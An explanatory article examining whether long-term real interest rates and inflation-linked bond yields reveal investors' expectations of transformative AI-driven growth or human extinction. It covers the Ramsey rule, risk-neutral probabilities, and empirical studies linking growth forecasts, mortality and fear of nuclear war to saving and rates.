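# Real interest rates and asset prices as implicit forecasts of transformative AI and human extinction

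## What is a real interest rate, and how can a price contain a forecast?

A real interest rate is the return on a loan after inflation. A loan moves spending power from one date to another, so the rate borrowers and lenders agree on depends partly on how well off they expect to be when the loan is repaid. Long-term rates may therefore provide evidence about what people expect. In *AGI and the EMH*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argued that long-term real rates would be high if investors expected AI either to speed up growth enormously or to end humanity. Rates at the time were low. Judging whether bond prices can reveal such expectations requires some bond arithmetic and a little theory of why people save.

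### Bonds and their yields

Most government bonds are nominal, which means the government promises fixed sums of money and inflation reduces what those sums will buy. A lender who earns 5% in a year when prices rise by 2% can buy about 3% more at the end of it, so the real interest rate is about 3%. This subtraction is easy once a loan is over. But nobody knows what inflation will be over a 30-year loan that begins today, so a researcher who wants the real rate on a nominal bond must guess what inflation investors expect, and the guess can easily be wrong. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) gives the example of September 2023, when US inflation over the previous year was 3.7%. A simple statistical rule would have predicted that inflation would stay at that rate, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%. An error of one percentage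 point is large for real rates, which have often been between 0% and 3%.

Inflation-linked bonds remove the need to guess future inflation. The United States has issued them since 1997 as Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS), now with terms of 5, 10 or 30 years. According to the US Treasury's *Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities (TIPS)*, their principal rises and falls with the Consumer Price Index, and every six months the holder receives a fixed rate of interest on the adjusted principal. At maturity the holder receives the adjusted or original principal, whichever is greater.

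The TIPS that matures in February 2056 pays interest of 2.375% a year. When the US Treasury first sold it, on 19 February 2026, investors paid 97.93 for each 100 of principal, according to the Treasury's *Treasury Auction Results* (2026). Because they paid slightly less than 100, their real yield was slightly higher than the interest rate, at 2.473%. When the Treasury sold more of the same bond on 20 August, the price was 88.32 and the real yield was 2.973%, according to Enna's *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%* (2026). The bond's terms had not changed, but buyers paid about 10% less for the same promised payments, so their yield was half a percentage point higher. Price and yield always move in opposite directions, because the yield is the rate of return that a given set of payments earns on the price paid.

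Enna put the yield on an ordinary 30-year Treasury bond that day at about 5.23%. The gap between the two yields, 2.26 percentage points, is the breakeven inflation rate: if inflation averages more than that over the life of the bonds, the TIPS is the better purchase. EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Real Yield Climbs to 2.91%* (2026) reports a similar gap for ten-year bonds in early December 2026, with a real yield of 2.91% and a nominal yield of 5.07%.

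For theory, a zero-coupon bond is more convenient. It makes one payment at maturity and none before, so its price involves only two dates. If V is today's price of one unit of goods delivered in T years, the zero-coupon yield y is the number that satisfies

V = 1 / (1 + y)^T.

At a yield of 2.5%, one unit paid in 30 years costs 0.477 today. At 3% it costs 0.412, which is 14% less. This fall is steeper than for the bond maturing in 2056 because a zero-coupon bond pays nothing until the end of the 30 years.

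A TIPS yield only approximates a real interest rate, because it also reflects other features of the bond. Someone who ties up money for 30 years may have to sell early at a bad price, as a February 2026 buyer would have by August, and will want some extra return for that risk, called a term premium. TIPS are also harder to sell quickly than ordinary Treasury bonds, which adds a liquidity premium, while the floor under the principal benefits the buyer and so lowers the yield. In their working paper, Chow and colleagues judge that these distortions are plausibly "not too large". Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, are more cautious. They accept real yields as a first approximation to the long-run real rate but argue that changing premiums greatly complicate their use, and they use four different statistical models to remove the premiums.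 A change in the premiums could fully explain a half-point move in yields, but not the far larger rise that would occur if investors were certain of an AI growth explosion.

### What a payment is worth in two futures

An extra $1,000 matters more to a person who lives on $20,000 a year than to one who lives on $200,000. Economists call the value of one more unit of consumption marginal utility, and assume it falls as consumption rises. A common formula sets marginal utility equal to c^(−γ), where c is consumption and γ (gamma) measures how quickly marginal utility falls. With γ = 1, a person whose consumption rises tenfold values an extra unit a tenth as much.

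People therefore prefer to spread their spending over time, which is known as consumption smoothing. Those who expect to be much richer later have little reason to save now, because they would give up spending they value highly for spending they will hardly notice.

A small example shows how this gets into the price of a bond. In a hypothetical economy, identical people each consume one unit today. Their time preference ρ (rho), the rate at which they discount the future just for being later, is zero, and their γ is 1. Over the next thirty years, consumption will either double, which takes growth of about 2.3% a year (the ordinary future), or multiply by 20 (the rich future). Everyone gives the rich future a probability of 20%.

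| Future | Probability | Consumption (today = 1) | Stochastic discount factor | State price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.80 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Rich | 0.20 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.01 |

The stochastic discount factor is the marginal utility of consumption in a given future divided by its marginal utility today. It is called stochastic because it depends on which future arrives. If people are impatient, the ratio is also multiplied by a factor that shrinks as ρ or the wait increases. Multiplying the discount factor by a future's probability gives the state price, which is what people would pay today for one unit of consumption delivered only in that future. They would pay 0.40 units for a promise of one unit in the ordinary future and 0.01 for the same promise in the rich future. A safe zero-coupon bond pays in both, so it costs 0.41 and yields 3.0%.

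In general, an asset's price equals the expected value of the discount factor times the payment. Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, write this as V = E[M·Y], where M is the discount factor and Y the payment, and point out that it requires only the absence of arbitrage (free, riskless profits). They study bonds, as the example does, because a safe bond pays one unit whatever happens, so Y drops out and the price is the expected discount factor. The price of a share also depends on what the company will pay its owners, so a rise could come from either the discount factor or the payments.

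Suppose people were at first sure of the ordinary future, so the bond cost 0.50 and yielded 2.3%. Then news persuades everyone that the rich future has a 20% chance. A unit in 30 years' time is now worth only 0.41 of a unit today on average, so holders try to sell the bond at 0.50 and spend the proceeds. Everyone else has heard the same news and will not pay 0.50, so the price drops to 0.41, where people are content to hold the bond again. The changed belief alone has raised the yield by 0.7 percentage points.

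Working backwards from the price to the belief is much harder. The rich future accounts for 0.01 of the bond's price of 0.41, or 2.4%, although everyone in the example thinks it 20% likely. Finance theorists call such shares risk-neutral probabilities, which Chow and colleagues describe as probabilities "reweighted by their marginal utility". The reweighting is severe in futures of extraordinary wealth, which are the most interesting ones for the question about AI. To recover the 20%, an outsider would need to know both how rich the rich future is and the value of γ. With the same beliefs and a γ of 2, the bond would yield 5.5%.

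The outsider also cannot see the two rows of the table, only the bond's price, which is the sum of the state prices. Many different sets of beliefs lead to the same sum. For example, the bond would still cost 0.41 if people ruled out the rich future and were certain of steady growth of 3.0% a year.

The possibility of a bad future pushes the yield down. Suppose people move five percentage points of probability from the ordinary future to a third one, in which consumption has fallen to half of today's level but the government still honours its bonds. A unit of consumption in that future is worth two units today, so this 5% chance contributes 0.10 to the price of the bond, ten times as much as the 20% chance of riches. The price rises to 0.485 and the yield falls back to 2.4%. Someone who watched only the yield would see almost no sign that people expect a twentyfold rise in living standards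 with 20% probability. The calculation also assumes that somebody is alive to spend the payment.

### Why traders' knowledge should reach the price

Real investors, unlike those considered so far, disagree with one another. The case for reading forecasts in prices rests on the efficient market hypothesis, the claim that prices already reflect available information because anyone who knew better could profit by trading. Suppose an investor thinks explosive growth is more likely than the price of a 30-year bond implies. She can sell the bond, or borrow one and sell it, and buy it back at a lower price once others agree with her. Her selling pushes the price towards her view. Other investors trade on their own information too, until nobody sees a profit worth the risk. People with more money can push prices further, so, as Chow and colleagues remark, one can crudely think of asset prices as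 a wealth-weighted average of investors' views. Prices don't measure the average opinion of the public or of AI researchers.

In Chow and colleagues' version of the hypothesis, the current price is the best available guess at true value, so nobody can say in advance whether it should be higher or lower, even though it is "almost certainly wrong". They add that the stakes are unusually large for real interest rates. Investors value shares, land and everything else by discounting future payments, and the discount depends on the real rate. Chow and colleagues therefore reason that if the real rate is wrong, every asset price is wrong, and whoever notices could make a great deal of money.

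They also give two examples of share prices that seemed to reflect information before it was public. After the space shuttle Challenger exploded, investors appear to have singled out the responsible contractor before any definitive information was released. And when the United States announced hydrogen bomb tests in 1954, the economist Armen Alchian noticed that shares in lithium producers had risen by 461% while those of firms producing other radioactive metals stayed flat. He circulated a paper that named lithium as the material in the bombs, and his employer, the research organisation RAND, suppressed it. These cases differ from forecasting when a technology that nobody has built will arrive, because in both of them the answer already existed and some people knew it. Traders who forecast the arrival date correctly may also wait decades for their reward.

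The hypothesis is hard to test directly because of the joint hypothesis problem, which the economist Eugene Fama described in 1970. Showing that a price is wrong requires a theory of the right price, and when the two disagree, the theory may be at fault. In the two-future economy, a yield of 3.0% is exactly right if γ is 1 and far too low if γ is 2. So if real interest rates seem surprisingly low given what AI researchers expect, the error may lie with the investors, the researchers, or the formula that links expectations to rates.

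### What counts as transformative AI

The term "transformative AI" goes back to Holden Karnofsky, who in 2016 used it for AI that changes the human trajectory at least as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. For their calculations, Chow and colleagues split it into two cases. They call AI aligned and transformative if its goals match human values and it causes world output to grow by more than 30% a year, and unaligned if it causes human extinction. They present the 30% as a rough figure and take it from the researcher Tom Davidson, who uses it to mark growth about ten times faster than today's. At that pace the world economy would double about every two years and eight months.

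Large changes can fall short of this. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) calibrate a model to company investment and industry forecasts and find expected long-term growth of about 7% a year. *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) treats AI as transformative if it can automate most human labour, and models growth rising from 2% to 11%. Neither case meets the 30% test, yet 30 years of growth at 11% would multiply output by 23, more than in the table's rich future. The price of a 30-year bond depends on how much people expect to consume when it matures, and steady growth at 11% can raise consumption as much by then as a late burst at 30%. Chow and colleagues similarly say that consumption needs only to "end up high" within the horizon. Low yields that seem to rule out explosive growth therefore bear on slower transformations too, and a rise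 in yields would not by itself show which kind investors expected. Andrews and Farboodi set no threshold and ask about any AI with a large and lasting effect on living standards, including through existential risk.

The extinction half of the definition is also narrow. Chow and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which Stein-Perlman, Weinstein-Raun and Grace asked machine learning researchers about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the median respondent put the chance at 10%. Chow and colleagues' definition leaves out disempowerment. People who had permanently lost control of their future to AI systems might still be alive, and it is hard to say what a Treasury bond would be worth to them. If they were poor and the bond still paid, each payment would matter more to them, and fear of such a future would push yields down, as the chance of halved consumption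 did in the example. If nobody honoured the debt, the bond would be worthless, however badly they needed the money. They might also be comfortable and well fed but have no say in anything, in which case there would be no reason for bond yields to reflect the loss.

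## Why would expected AI growth or expected extinction raise real interest rates?

People who expect to be much richer have little reason to save, and Chow, Halperin and Mazlish pointed out that the same is true of people who expect to die soon. In both cases fewer people want to lend, so borrowers have to offer a higher real interest rate.

The three economists first made the argument in January 2023, in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where AI risk is a frequent topic. They turned the post into a working paper that November and retitled it *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* in December 2024. Andrews and Farboodi, who build on the June 2026 version, credit it with showing that growth expectations and discounting for existential risk affect interest rates in the same way. This has been the central claim since the original post, and it follows from a short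 calculation.

### A saver's choice

Consider a woman who consumes c₀ units this year and expects to consume c₁ next year. She is deciding whether to consume one unit less now and lend it at a real interest rate r. If she does, she loses the marginal utility of a unit today, c₀^(−γ), and in a year gets back 1 + r units, each with a marginal utility of c₁^(−γ). She discounts that future utility at the rate ρ because it comes later, and discounts it further because she may not be alive to enjoy it. Let h be the extinction hazard, the probability that humanity ends during the year, and let s = 1 − h be the probability that it survives.

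If lending is worth more to her than it costs, she will lend more. If it is worth less, she will borrow. She is content to do neither when

c₀^(−γ) = s × (1 + r) × c₁^(−γ) / (1 + ρ).

Economists call this condition the Euler equation. If her consumption grows at the rate g, then c₁ = (1 + g) × c₀, and rearranging gives

1 + r = (1 + ρ) × (1 + g)^γ / (1 − h).

When all the percentages are small, multiplying these terms comes to nearly the same thing as adding them up:

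r = ρ + h + γg.

This is the Ramsey rule with the extinction hazard written out separately. Chow and colleagues include the hazard in ρ instead. Their σ stands for γ in the forum post but for 1/γ in the November 2023 draft. The draft also defines δ as the probability of death but uses it in the Euler equation as the probability of survival.

The calculation for one person also gives the market rate if everyone is in her position, because at any lower rate everyone would want to borrow and no one would want to lend. Halperin has compared this to the market for apples, where a smaller supply also raises the price.

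### What the rule predicts

For a rough calculation, Chow and colleagues set ρ to 1% and γ to 1 (log utility). If consumption per person grows by 1% a year, the real interest rate should be 2%, which was close to actual rates in rich countries when they wrote. If growth rises to 30%, their threshold for aligned transformative AI, the rate should be 31%. Real rates had never gone above 5% in their data.

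The same formula also applies to extinction. Suppose growth stays at 1% but everyone is certain that humanity has a 5% chance of going extinct each year. The table compares the three cases under both the simple rule and the exact formula, and includes the price of a zero-coupon bond.

| What people are sure of | Real rate, simple rule | Real rate, exact | Price today of $1,000 due in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
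| 1% growth, no extinction hazard | 2% | 2.0% | $550 |
| 30% growth, no extinction hazard | 31% | 31.3% | $0.28 |
| 1% growth, 5% extinction hazard | 7% | 7.4% | $118 |

Buyers pay what the bond would otherwise be worth, multiplied by the chance that someone will be alive to collect. With a 5% extinction hazard every year, that chance is 21% after 30 years, so the last price, $118, is 21% of $550. This hazard implies a 79% chance of extinction within the life of the bond, but it raises the rate far less than certain growth of 30% does.

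The two predictions also differ because γ multiplies growth but not the hazard, so a 5% hazard adds about five percentage points whatever γ is. Economists disagree about γ, and Chow and colleagues give its usual range as 0.5 to 5. By the simple rule, 30% growth could then mean a real rate anywhere from 16% to 151%. The upper figure is not a credible forecast, but even the lower one is more than three times the highest rate in their data.

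The simple rule is inaccurate for very large hazards. In their forum post, Chow and colleagues imagine someone who thinks humanity has a 50% chance of going extinct next year and who will otherwise have the same income as now. If she borrows $10 at zero interest, she expects to repay only $5 on average, because there is a 50% chance that she won't be alive to repay it. Borrowing remains attractive until the interest rate reaches 100%, at which point she owes $20 if she lives. The exact formula also gives 100% if ρ is zero, while the simple rule gives 50%.

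A high real rate doesn't show whether people expect faster growth or extinction. A rate of 7% could come from growth of 1% and an extinction hazard of 5%, or from growth of 6% and no hazard. This helps Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, because a low rate is then evidence against both. Share prices would be harder to use, because extinction would make shares worthless while faster growth might make them more valuable.

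### When people are unsure what will happen

The analysis so far assumes that everyone knows the growth rate and the extinction hazard. Under uncertainty, the Euler equation uses the average marginal utility across all possible futures, as in the earlier bond example with an ordinary and a rich future. Extinction adds a future in which a payment is worth nothing. Andrews and Farboodi express this as the stochastic discount factor falling to zero, because investors don't value payouts that arrive after everyone is dead.

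If people in that economy move five percentage points of probability from the ordinary future to extinction, the bond's price drops from 0.41 to 0.385 and its yield rises from 3.0% to 3.2%. The same shift towards halved consumption lowered the yield to 2.4%. Extinction has the smaller effect because it only removes the ordinary value of a payment. Together, a 5% chance of extinction and a 1.7% chance of halved consumption would leave the yield at 3.0%.

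Chow and colleagues accept that survivable disasters probably lower real rates, and they restrict their claim to extinction. This limits what anyone can infer from bond prices, because investors who fear AI probably have a range of bad outcomes in mind.

Uncertainty about growth also lowers the rate. If the logarithm of consumption growth follows a bell curve with mean g and variance v, the rule becomes

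r = ρ + h + γg − ½γ²v.

In ordinary times the last term has little effect. With γ equal to 1 and a standard deviation of two percentage points, it lowers the rate by 0.02 points. With a standard deviation of 20 points, it lowers the rate by two points, which would outweigh a one-point increase in expected growth. News about AI could therefore lower rates if it made people expect faster growth but also made them much less certain about it.

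### Does the result depend on the model?

Chow and colleagues also looked at models that don't assume people are identical and can all borrow freely. In one kind, people face risks to their own income, such as losing a job, and cannot borrow to get through a bad year. They save more as a precaution, so the real rate is lower at any given level of growth or extinction hazard, but in the standard case an extra point of either raises the rate by as much as in the simpler model.

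In overlapping-generations models, people live for a limited time and the lives of young and old overlap. With log utility, the simplest version gives the familiar interest-rate rule plus a term that depends on population growth and capital's share of income, and economic growth and mortality risk still raise the rate.

Unequal gains complicate this further, because if only a small elite expects to become rich, everyone else still has reason to save. Chow and colleagues argued that the elite's wish to spend early would dominate because wealthier investors have more influence on prices, and that growth above 30% could not happen without benefits across the whole economy. The first argument works only if the future winners already trade enough bonds to move prices.

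In some models, faster growth leaves real rates unchanged, for instance because people care only about how their consumption compares with their neighbours', or because new products keep an extra dollar as valuable as ever. A higher risk of extinction still raises rates in these models. The theoretical case that growth raises rates is therefore weaker than the case for extinction risk, although the predicted effect of growth is much larger.

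Companies that expect AI to be profitable will also push rates up by borrowing to invest. Christensen and Rudebusch quote a February 2026 speech in which Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, said that businesses would need more capital and that households expecting higher wages might save less. Barr had already modestly raised his estimate of the long-run real policy rate because of higher productivity. Borrowing by companies supports the prediction that AI will raise rates, but it makes a rise harder to interpret, because a company may borrow to build data centres when it expects good profits in an economy that grows at only 3% a year.

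### Why long-term bonds?

Short-term real rates depend heavily on central banks. When a central bank raises its policy rate, prices and wages take time to adjust, so the real rate rises too. People then spend less and growth slows, so over a business cycle an unusually high real rate can cause low growth. Over decades, Chow and colleagues expect high real rates to accompany high growth, because prices and wages have had time to adjust and expected growth drives the rate. They therefore use maturities of ten years or more and give most weight to those of 30 to 50 years.

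A bond's maturity also determines which expected events affect its yield. If everyone expected growth of 1% for 20 years and then 30% for ten years, a 20-year bond would yield 2% and a 30-year bond about 11%, assuming log utility and a ρ of 1%. The 20-year yield would not reflect the later growth at all. In a 2026 podcast interview, David Beckworth asked Halperin whether the eventual death of the universe should make interest rates very high. Halperin answered that it should, but only on loans that last until then.

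### The inference from low rates

The low rates in the forum post came from several countries. The US 30-year real rate was below zero as recently as March 2022, averaged 0.7% over that year and ended it at 1.6%. In autumn 2021 the British government sold a 50-year inflation-linked bond with a real yield of −2.4%, which turns £100 of purchasing power into about £30 by the end of the term. Austria had a 100-year bond that yielded less than 3% before subtracting inflation.

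Chow and colleagues concluded that investors did not see a high probability of either explosive growth or extinction in the next 30 to 50 years. If investors were right, transformative AI was probably a long way off, and people who expected it soon should revise their forecasts. If investors were badly wrong, real rates were too low and would rise once others noticed.

They thought the first more likely because they had a fairly strong prior belief that markets are efficient. They regarded low rates as the best available "outside view" of AI timelines, meaning a forecast that does not depend on a detailed theory of the technology, but they advised readers to combine it with other approaches. They judged that the market was "decisively rejecting" transformative AI within ten years, but said only that it did not seem to put particularly high odds on transformative AI within 30 to 50 years.

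If the market was wrong, anyone who expected transformative AI soon could bet on rising rates, and philanthropists could borrow cheaply and spend the money immediately on causes such as AI safety. By one rough estimate, the mistake would be worth $1 trillion in the US Treasury market alone.

Even without transformative AI, the rule predicts too high a real rate. With growth of 1.8%, it gives 2.8%, while the actual 30-year rate was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues call this a known problem with such simple models and say that adding precautionary saving, among other things, would lower the prediction. They therefore rely on the size of the change that AI should cause and put little weight on the level. But the 30-year real rate rose by two percentage points during 2022, and they thought inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy were much more plausible causes than AI. If such factors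 can move the rate by two points in a year, a low rate is strong evidence only against beliefs that would move it by much more, which include near-certainty of 30% growth within the decade but not a small chance of such growth in the 2040s.

One commenter on the post objected that traders probably had no estimate of transformative AI. Prices can only reflect the thinking that traders have done, so on this view low rates showed that nobody had considered the question. Others replied that AI was too widely discussed for investors to have missed it, and that investors who ignore an important probability give up profits.

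The objection was more persuasive in January 2023 than it is now. In February 2026 an essay by Citrini, written as if from June 2028, described an economy in which AI had replaced white-collar workers and consumer demand had collapsed. The essay spread widely, and share prices fell at about the same time. Nobody has established that it caused the fall, but Halperin took the episode as a sign of how far ahead investors look.

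He made that remark in the podcast interview with Beckworth, recorded on 31 March 2026 and published by the Mercatus Center as *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026). The US 30-year real rate was then 2.75%, which he described as the highest in 20 or 25 years but within historical norms. He contrasted this rate with the beliefs of people he knows in San Francisco, who expect AI to soon bring either enormous prosperity or human extinction. They are acting on these beliefs by investing tens of billions of dollars and building their careers and organisations around them.

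Halperin thinks this doesn't show in interest rates because investors as a whole don't share the expectation with much confidence, and he thinks markets are fairly good at predicting the future. Beckworth suggested that one side must eventually be proved wrong, with either bankruptcies or a take-off in growth. Halperin disagreed, saying that AI companies could keep growing very fast and the economy could have something like the boom of the late 1990s without getting anywhere near 30% growth in the next five years. He believes growth could accelerate much more in the long run if AI comes close to automating all human labour.

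He was also careful about how much he could infer from the rate. He said growth of 10% or more would certainly push it up a lot. Growth of 5% would be astonishing by American standards, but it would be hard to detect in the rate, because long-term rates had already risen by three or four percentage points since the depths of the pandemic, probably because of monetary policy. He thought borrowing by AI companies was probably raising rates as well, and mentioned a Meta bond of about $27 billion.

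Halperin's caution about moderate growth applies at least as much to extinction. With log utility and a ρ of 1%, the simple rule gives a real rate of 2.75% for steady growth of 1.75% and no extinction hazard. It gives the same rate for growth of 1% and an extinction hazard of 0.75% a year, which amounts to a 20% chance that humanity ends within 30 years.

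## Do real interest rates follow growth expectations and fear of death in practice?

Researchers can already test the Ramsey rule. It predicts that real rates will be higher when people expect faster growth, and that people who expect to die sooner will save less. Both predictions have some support, but economists dispute the first, and nearly all the evidence for the second concerns the deaths of individuals.

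### Growth forecasts and bond yields

In their November 2023 draft, Chow and colleagues compared ten-year real rates with the growth that professional forecasters expected over the same ten years. The forecasts came from Consensus Economics, which has surveyed forecasters in 89 countries, twice a year until 2014 and quarterly since then. Chow and colleagues had yields on inflation-linked bonds for 14 countries. To cover more countries, they also subtracted forecasters' expected inflation from the yields on ordinary ten-year bonds.

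A government that might default has to pay a higher yield whatever its growth prospects, so both measures needed a correction for default risk. Chow and colleagues estimated the correction from the price of credit default swaps, contracts that insure a lender against default.

They then fitted the line r = α + β × E(g), where E(g) is expected growth. If the Ramsey rule holds and nothing else moves rates and expected growth together, β estimates γ.

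| Measure of the real rate | β for expected consumption growth | β for expected GDP growth | Variance explained | Observations per regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation-linked yields | 0.65 | 0.60 | 21–27% | about 400 |
| Nominal yields minus surveyed inflation | 0.19 | 0.19 | 1% | 1,700–2,000 |

Inflation-linked yields were 0.65 percentage points higher on average where forecasters expected consumption to grow one percentage point faster. All four coefficients are statistically significant, but those in the second row are less than a third as large. Chow and colleagues attribute the smaller coefficients to imprecise measures of inflation expectations and default risk, especially in emerging markets. Purely random errors in the real rate would worsen the fit without shrinking the coefficients, so this explanation works only if the errors are related to growth. They could be if, for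 example, investors demand extra compensation for risk from countries with poor growth prospects.

Both lines also predict a real rate of about −2% for a country with no expected growth, whereas the rule in its simplest form predicts ρ, which should be positive. Chow and colleagues put more trust in changes in real rates than in their level, partly because the level is so hard to measure. They ran 12 regressions of changes in real rates on changes in expected growth, measured between consecutive surveys and over two and five years. All the coefficients were positive, ranging from 0.23 to 0.99, and their average of 0.53 is near the bottom of the usual range for γ. But changes in expected growth never explained more than 10% of the variance in real rates, and in several regressions they explained only 1%.

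These regressions cannot show that growth expectations cause rates to move. A financial crisis could lower both, and forecasters may look at bond yields when they write their forecasts. Chow and colleagues planned a better test using announcements of new patents. These announcements give people a reason to expect growth, and they have little to do with monetary policy or the state of the economy. The introduction to the 2023 draft already lists this test as evidence, but the section for it contains only the words "In progress". The abstract of the December 2024 version still claims a causal effect, based on the cross-country data.

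### Did high rates precede fast growth?

Chow and colleagues reported in their original forum post that real rates have been correlated with later growth. In the draft, they plot the real rate at the end of each year against GDP growth over the following 10, 15 or 20 years in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada. Higher rates tended to come before faster growth, which they take as evidence that investors' growth forecasts were rational.

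The chart has far fewer independent observations than dots. The US yields start in 1999 and the growth data end in 2022, so there are only four US points at the 20-year horizon, and those four periods have 17 years in common. There are 17 British points, but they cover 36 years, which is less than two separate 20-year periods. Populations also aged and grew more slowly during these decades, which would tend to lower both growth and real rates even if investors had no foresight.

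Other factors were also pushing rates down. Rachel and Smith (2015, quoted in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read Pre-Liftoff Lollapalooza*) estimated that long-term real rates fell by about 4.5 percentage points worldwide over 30 years. They thought slower growth was one cause, but that shifts in saving and investment mattered more, driven by factors such as ageing, inequality and cheaper capital goods.

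The economist Sebastian Hillenbrand found that the fall in long-term US yields happened almost entirely in three-day windows around the Federal Reserve's policy meetings, and Christensen and Rudebusch confirmed this for inflation-linked bonds. Between July 1997 and the end of 2019, the ten-year TIPS yield fell by a total of about 3.7 percentage points on the 558 days in these windows and barely changed, on average, on the other 5,055. One would not expect this if growth forecasts drove yields directly, because news about growth arrives all year round. Hillenbrand argues that investors learn about the long-run outlook from the Fed. The pattern has broken down since 2020, and the recent rise in yields has happened outside the windows.

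Chow and colleagues used their fitted line to turn the real rates of late 2022 into growth forecasts, while warning that this took the data "far too seriously". The US ten-year rate of 1.6% implied growth of 2.6% a year over the next decade, and the British rate of −0.2% implied 0.7%.

### Longer histories

Studies that go further back mostly find a weaker link. Lunsford and West (2018), in *Some Evidence on Secular Drivers of U.S. Safe Real Rates*, compared the US real rate since 1890 with more than 30 variables that might influence it. They removed the business cycle by averaging the data over ten years or filtering out short-term movements. From 1950 to 2016, real rates were higher when GDP and consumption per person grew faster, as the theory predicts. Over the whole period, the correlations were small, and one was negative. They cite a 2016 study by Hamilton and co-authors that also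 found no reliable long-run link.

Lunsford and West's result for productivity is harder to reconcile with the idea that real rates follow growth. They found that real rates rose and fell with growth in total hours worked, but moved in the opposite direction to growth in total factor productivity, which is the part of output growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. All six of their productivity estimates were negative, and most were significant by a lenient standard (a 68% confidence interval), which they chose because they had so few separate decades of data. From the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s, for example, productivity growth rose while real rates fell. This matters because transformative AI would raise growth mainly through productivity. The GDP figures that Chow and colleagues use combine productivity with the size of the workforce, so a positive correlation with GDP growth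 does not show that real rates rise with productivity growth.

Some of the disagreement comes from the way these studies measure expected inflation. Lunsford and West had no surveys for most of their period, so from 1914 onwards they forecast each year's inflation from the previous 20 years. US inflation reached 20% in 1917. Their method projected much of this into the future, so the measured real rate plunged that year and again in 1946. If lenders expected prices to settle down after the war, the real return they expected was much higher than the measured rate. Rates and growth moved in opposite directions almost every year from 1914 to 1945, which weakens the correlation for the whole period.

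Chow and colleagues make this criticism of Lunsford and West and of a 2022 study by Borio and co-authors, which also inferred expected inflation from past inflation. It is a good objection to the weak GDP results but less convincing against the productivity result, which also holds for the years after 1950.

Lunsford and West used interest rates on loans of a few months, and monetary policy can hide the long-run link between such short-term rates and growth. Ten-year averages remove much of this effect, but not the effect of a policy that lasts for decades. Lunsford and West suspect that government measures to keep borrowing cheap were still holding US rates down in the 1950s. They also used actual rather than expected growth, and lenders in 1985 may not have foreseen the rise in productivity growth over the next 20 years.

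Using long-term rates does not settle the question, though. Rogoff, Rossi and Schmelzing (2024) studied seven centuries of them in *Long-Run Trends in Long-Maturity Real Rates, 1311–2022*. Most earlier research covered only the period since the Second World War, they noted in a VoxEU column. They found that real rates have fallen persistently since the Renaissance and tend to return to this downward trend after a shock. They also concluded that demographics and productivity were not "convincing drivers" over long spans (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *Cowen's Third Law, illustrated*, 2024).

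These seven centuries include the industrial revolution, when growth rose roughly tenfold, yet real rates continued their long decline. Chow and colleagues suspect that default risk explains this. In these data, rates jump during the Napoleonic wars, when lenders had good reason to doubt they would be repaid, and much of the decline since could be because governments gradually became more reliable borrowers. People may also have become more patient. Either change could have hidden the effect of growth, which need not have been large. If growth rose from 0.2% to 2% a year, for example, the rule with γ equal to 1 predicts that the real rate would rise by 1.8 percentage points, spread over generations.

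Judging by inflation-linked bonds, which avoid most of these measurement problems, growth expectations probably raise long-term rates but explain only a small part of their movement. Nobody has shown that expected productivity growth has the same effect as expected growth in general.

### Saving under the threat of death

Good tests of the effect of mortality are easier to find, because people sometimes learn that they will live longer or die sooner for reasons unrelated to their finances. Chow and colleagues review several such studies.

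Two studies in Malawi tested whether people save and invest more when they expect to live longer. Baranov and Kohler (2018) used differences in when and where a new AIDS therapy became available to estimate its effects. They found that longer life expectancy led people to save more and spend more on education. Treatment can also change people's health and earnings, so an experiment by Ciancio and co-authors (2020) is a cleaner test of the effect of expectations. They gave accurate information to people who had been too pessimistic about how long they would live, and these people then invested more in farming and livestock.

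Huntington's disease is an inherited condition that reduces life expectancy to about 60. Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey (2013) compared people who learned at different ages that they carried the gene. Those who found out earlier were 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. This large effect fits the theory well, because a degree takes time and money up front and brings benefits over decades.

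Heimer, Myrseth and Schoenle (2019) found a similar pattern in US survey data. After controlling for attitudes to risk, cognitive ability and socioeconomic background, they still found that people who were pessimistic about their own survival saved less. This is only a correlation, and some other difference between people may explain both the pessimism and the low saving.

Evidence on whole populations is scarcer. In Sri Lanka, deaths in childbirth fell sharply between 1946 and 1953, and Jayachandran and Lleras-Muney (2009) estimated that each additional year of life expectancy raised years of education by 3%. None of these studies measured an interest rate, and Chow and colleagues accept that lower saving by individuals need not raise rates across an economy. Lunsford and West offer some indirect support. In theory, real rates fall when people live longer, because they save more for retirement,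 and when middle-aged savers make up a larger share of the population. Of their 33 estimates for demographic variables like these, 29 had the predicted sign, and about half of those were statistically significant.

### Fear of nuclear war

Nuclear war is a closer parallel to extinction because it threatens everyone at once. In *Saving and the Fear of Nuclear War*, Slemrod (1986) proposed that a greater threat shortens people's planning horizons and makes them less willing to put off consumption. Slemrod tested this by adding measures of the perceived threat to a standard statistical model of postwar US saving.

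At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans told Gallup that the chance of a world war within ten years was 50% or higher. By 1989 this had fallen to 29%. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) examines how individuals' fear of nuclear war was related to their saving. In telephone surveys in April and October 1990, people who were more afraid of nuclear war were less likely to be saving and planned to save less relative to what they were already saving. The relationship held after controlling for demographic, economic and psychological differences. Russett and Slemrod described it as broadly consistent with other evidence on aggregate saving over time and across countries.

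The 2023 draft by Chow and colleagues reports some of these results backwards. It says that greater fear went with more saving in the 1990 survey and over the Cold War, which would contradict the theory these results are supposed to support. For a comparison of 19 rich countries in the 1980s, it reports the expected negative relationship between fear and saving. The mistake may come from the Doomsday Clock, which this research uses as one measure of nuclear danger. The clock shows more minutes to midnight when the danger is lower, so a positive correlation between minutes and saving means that people save less when they are more afraid.

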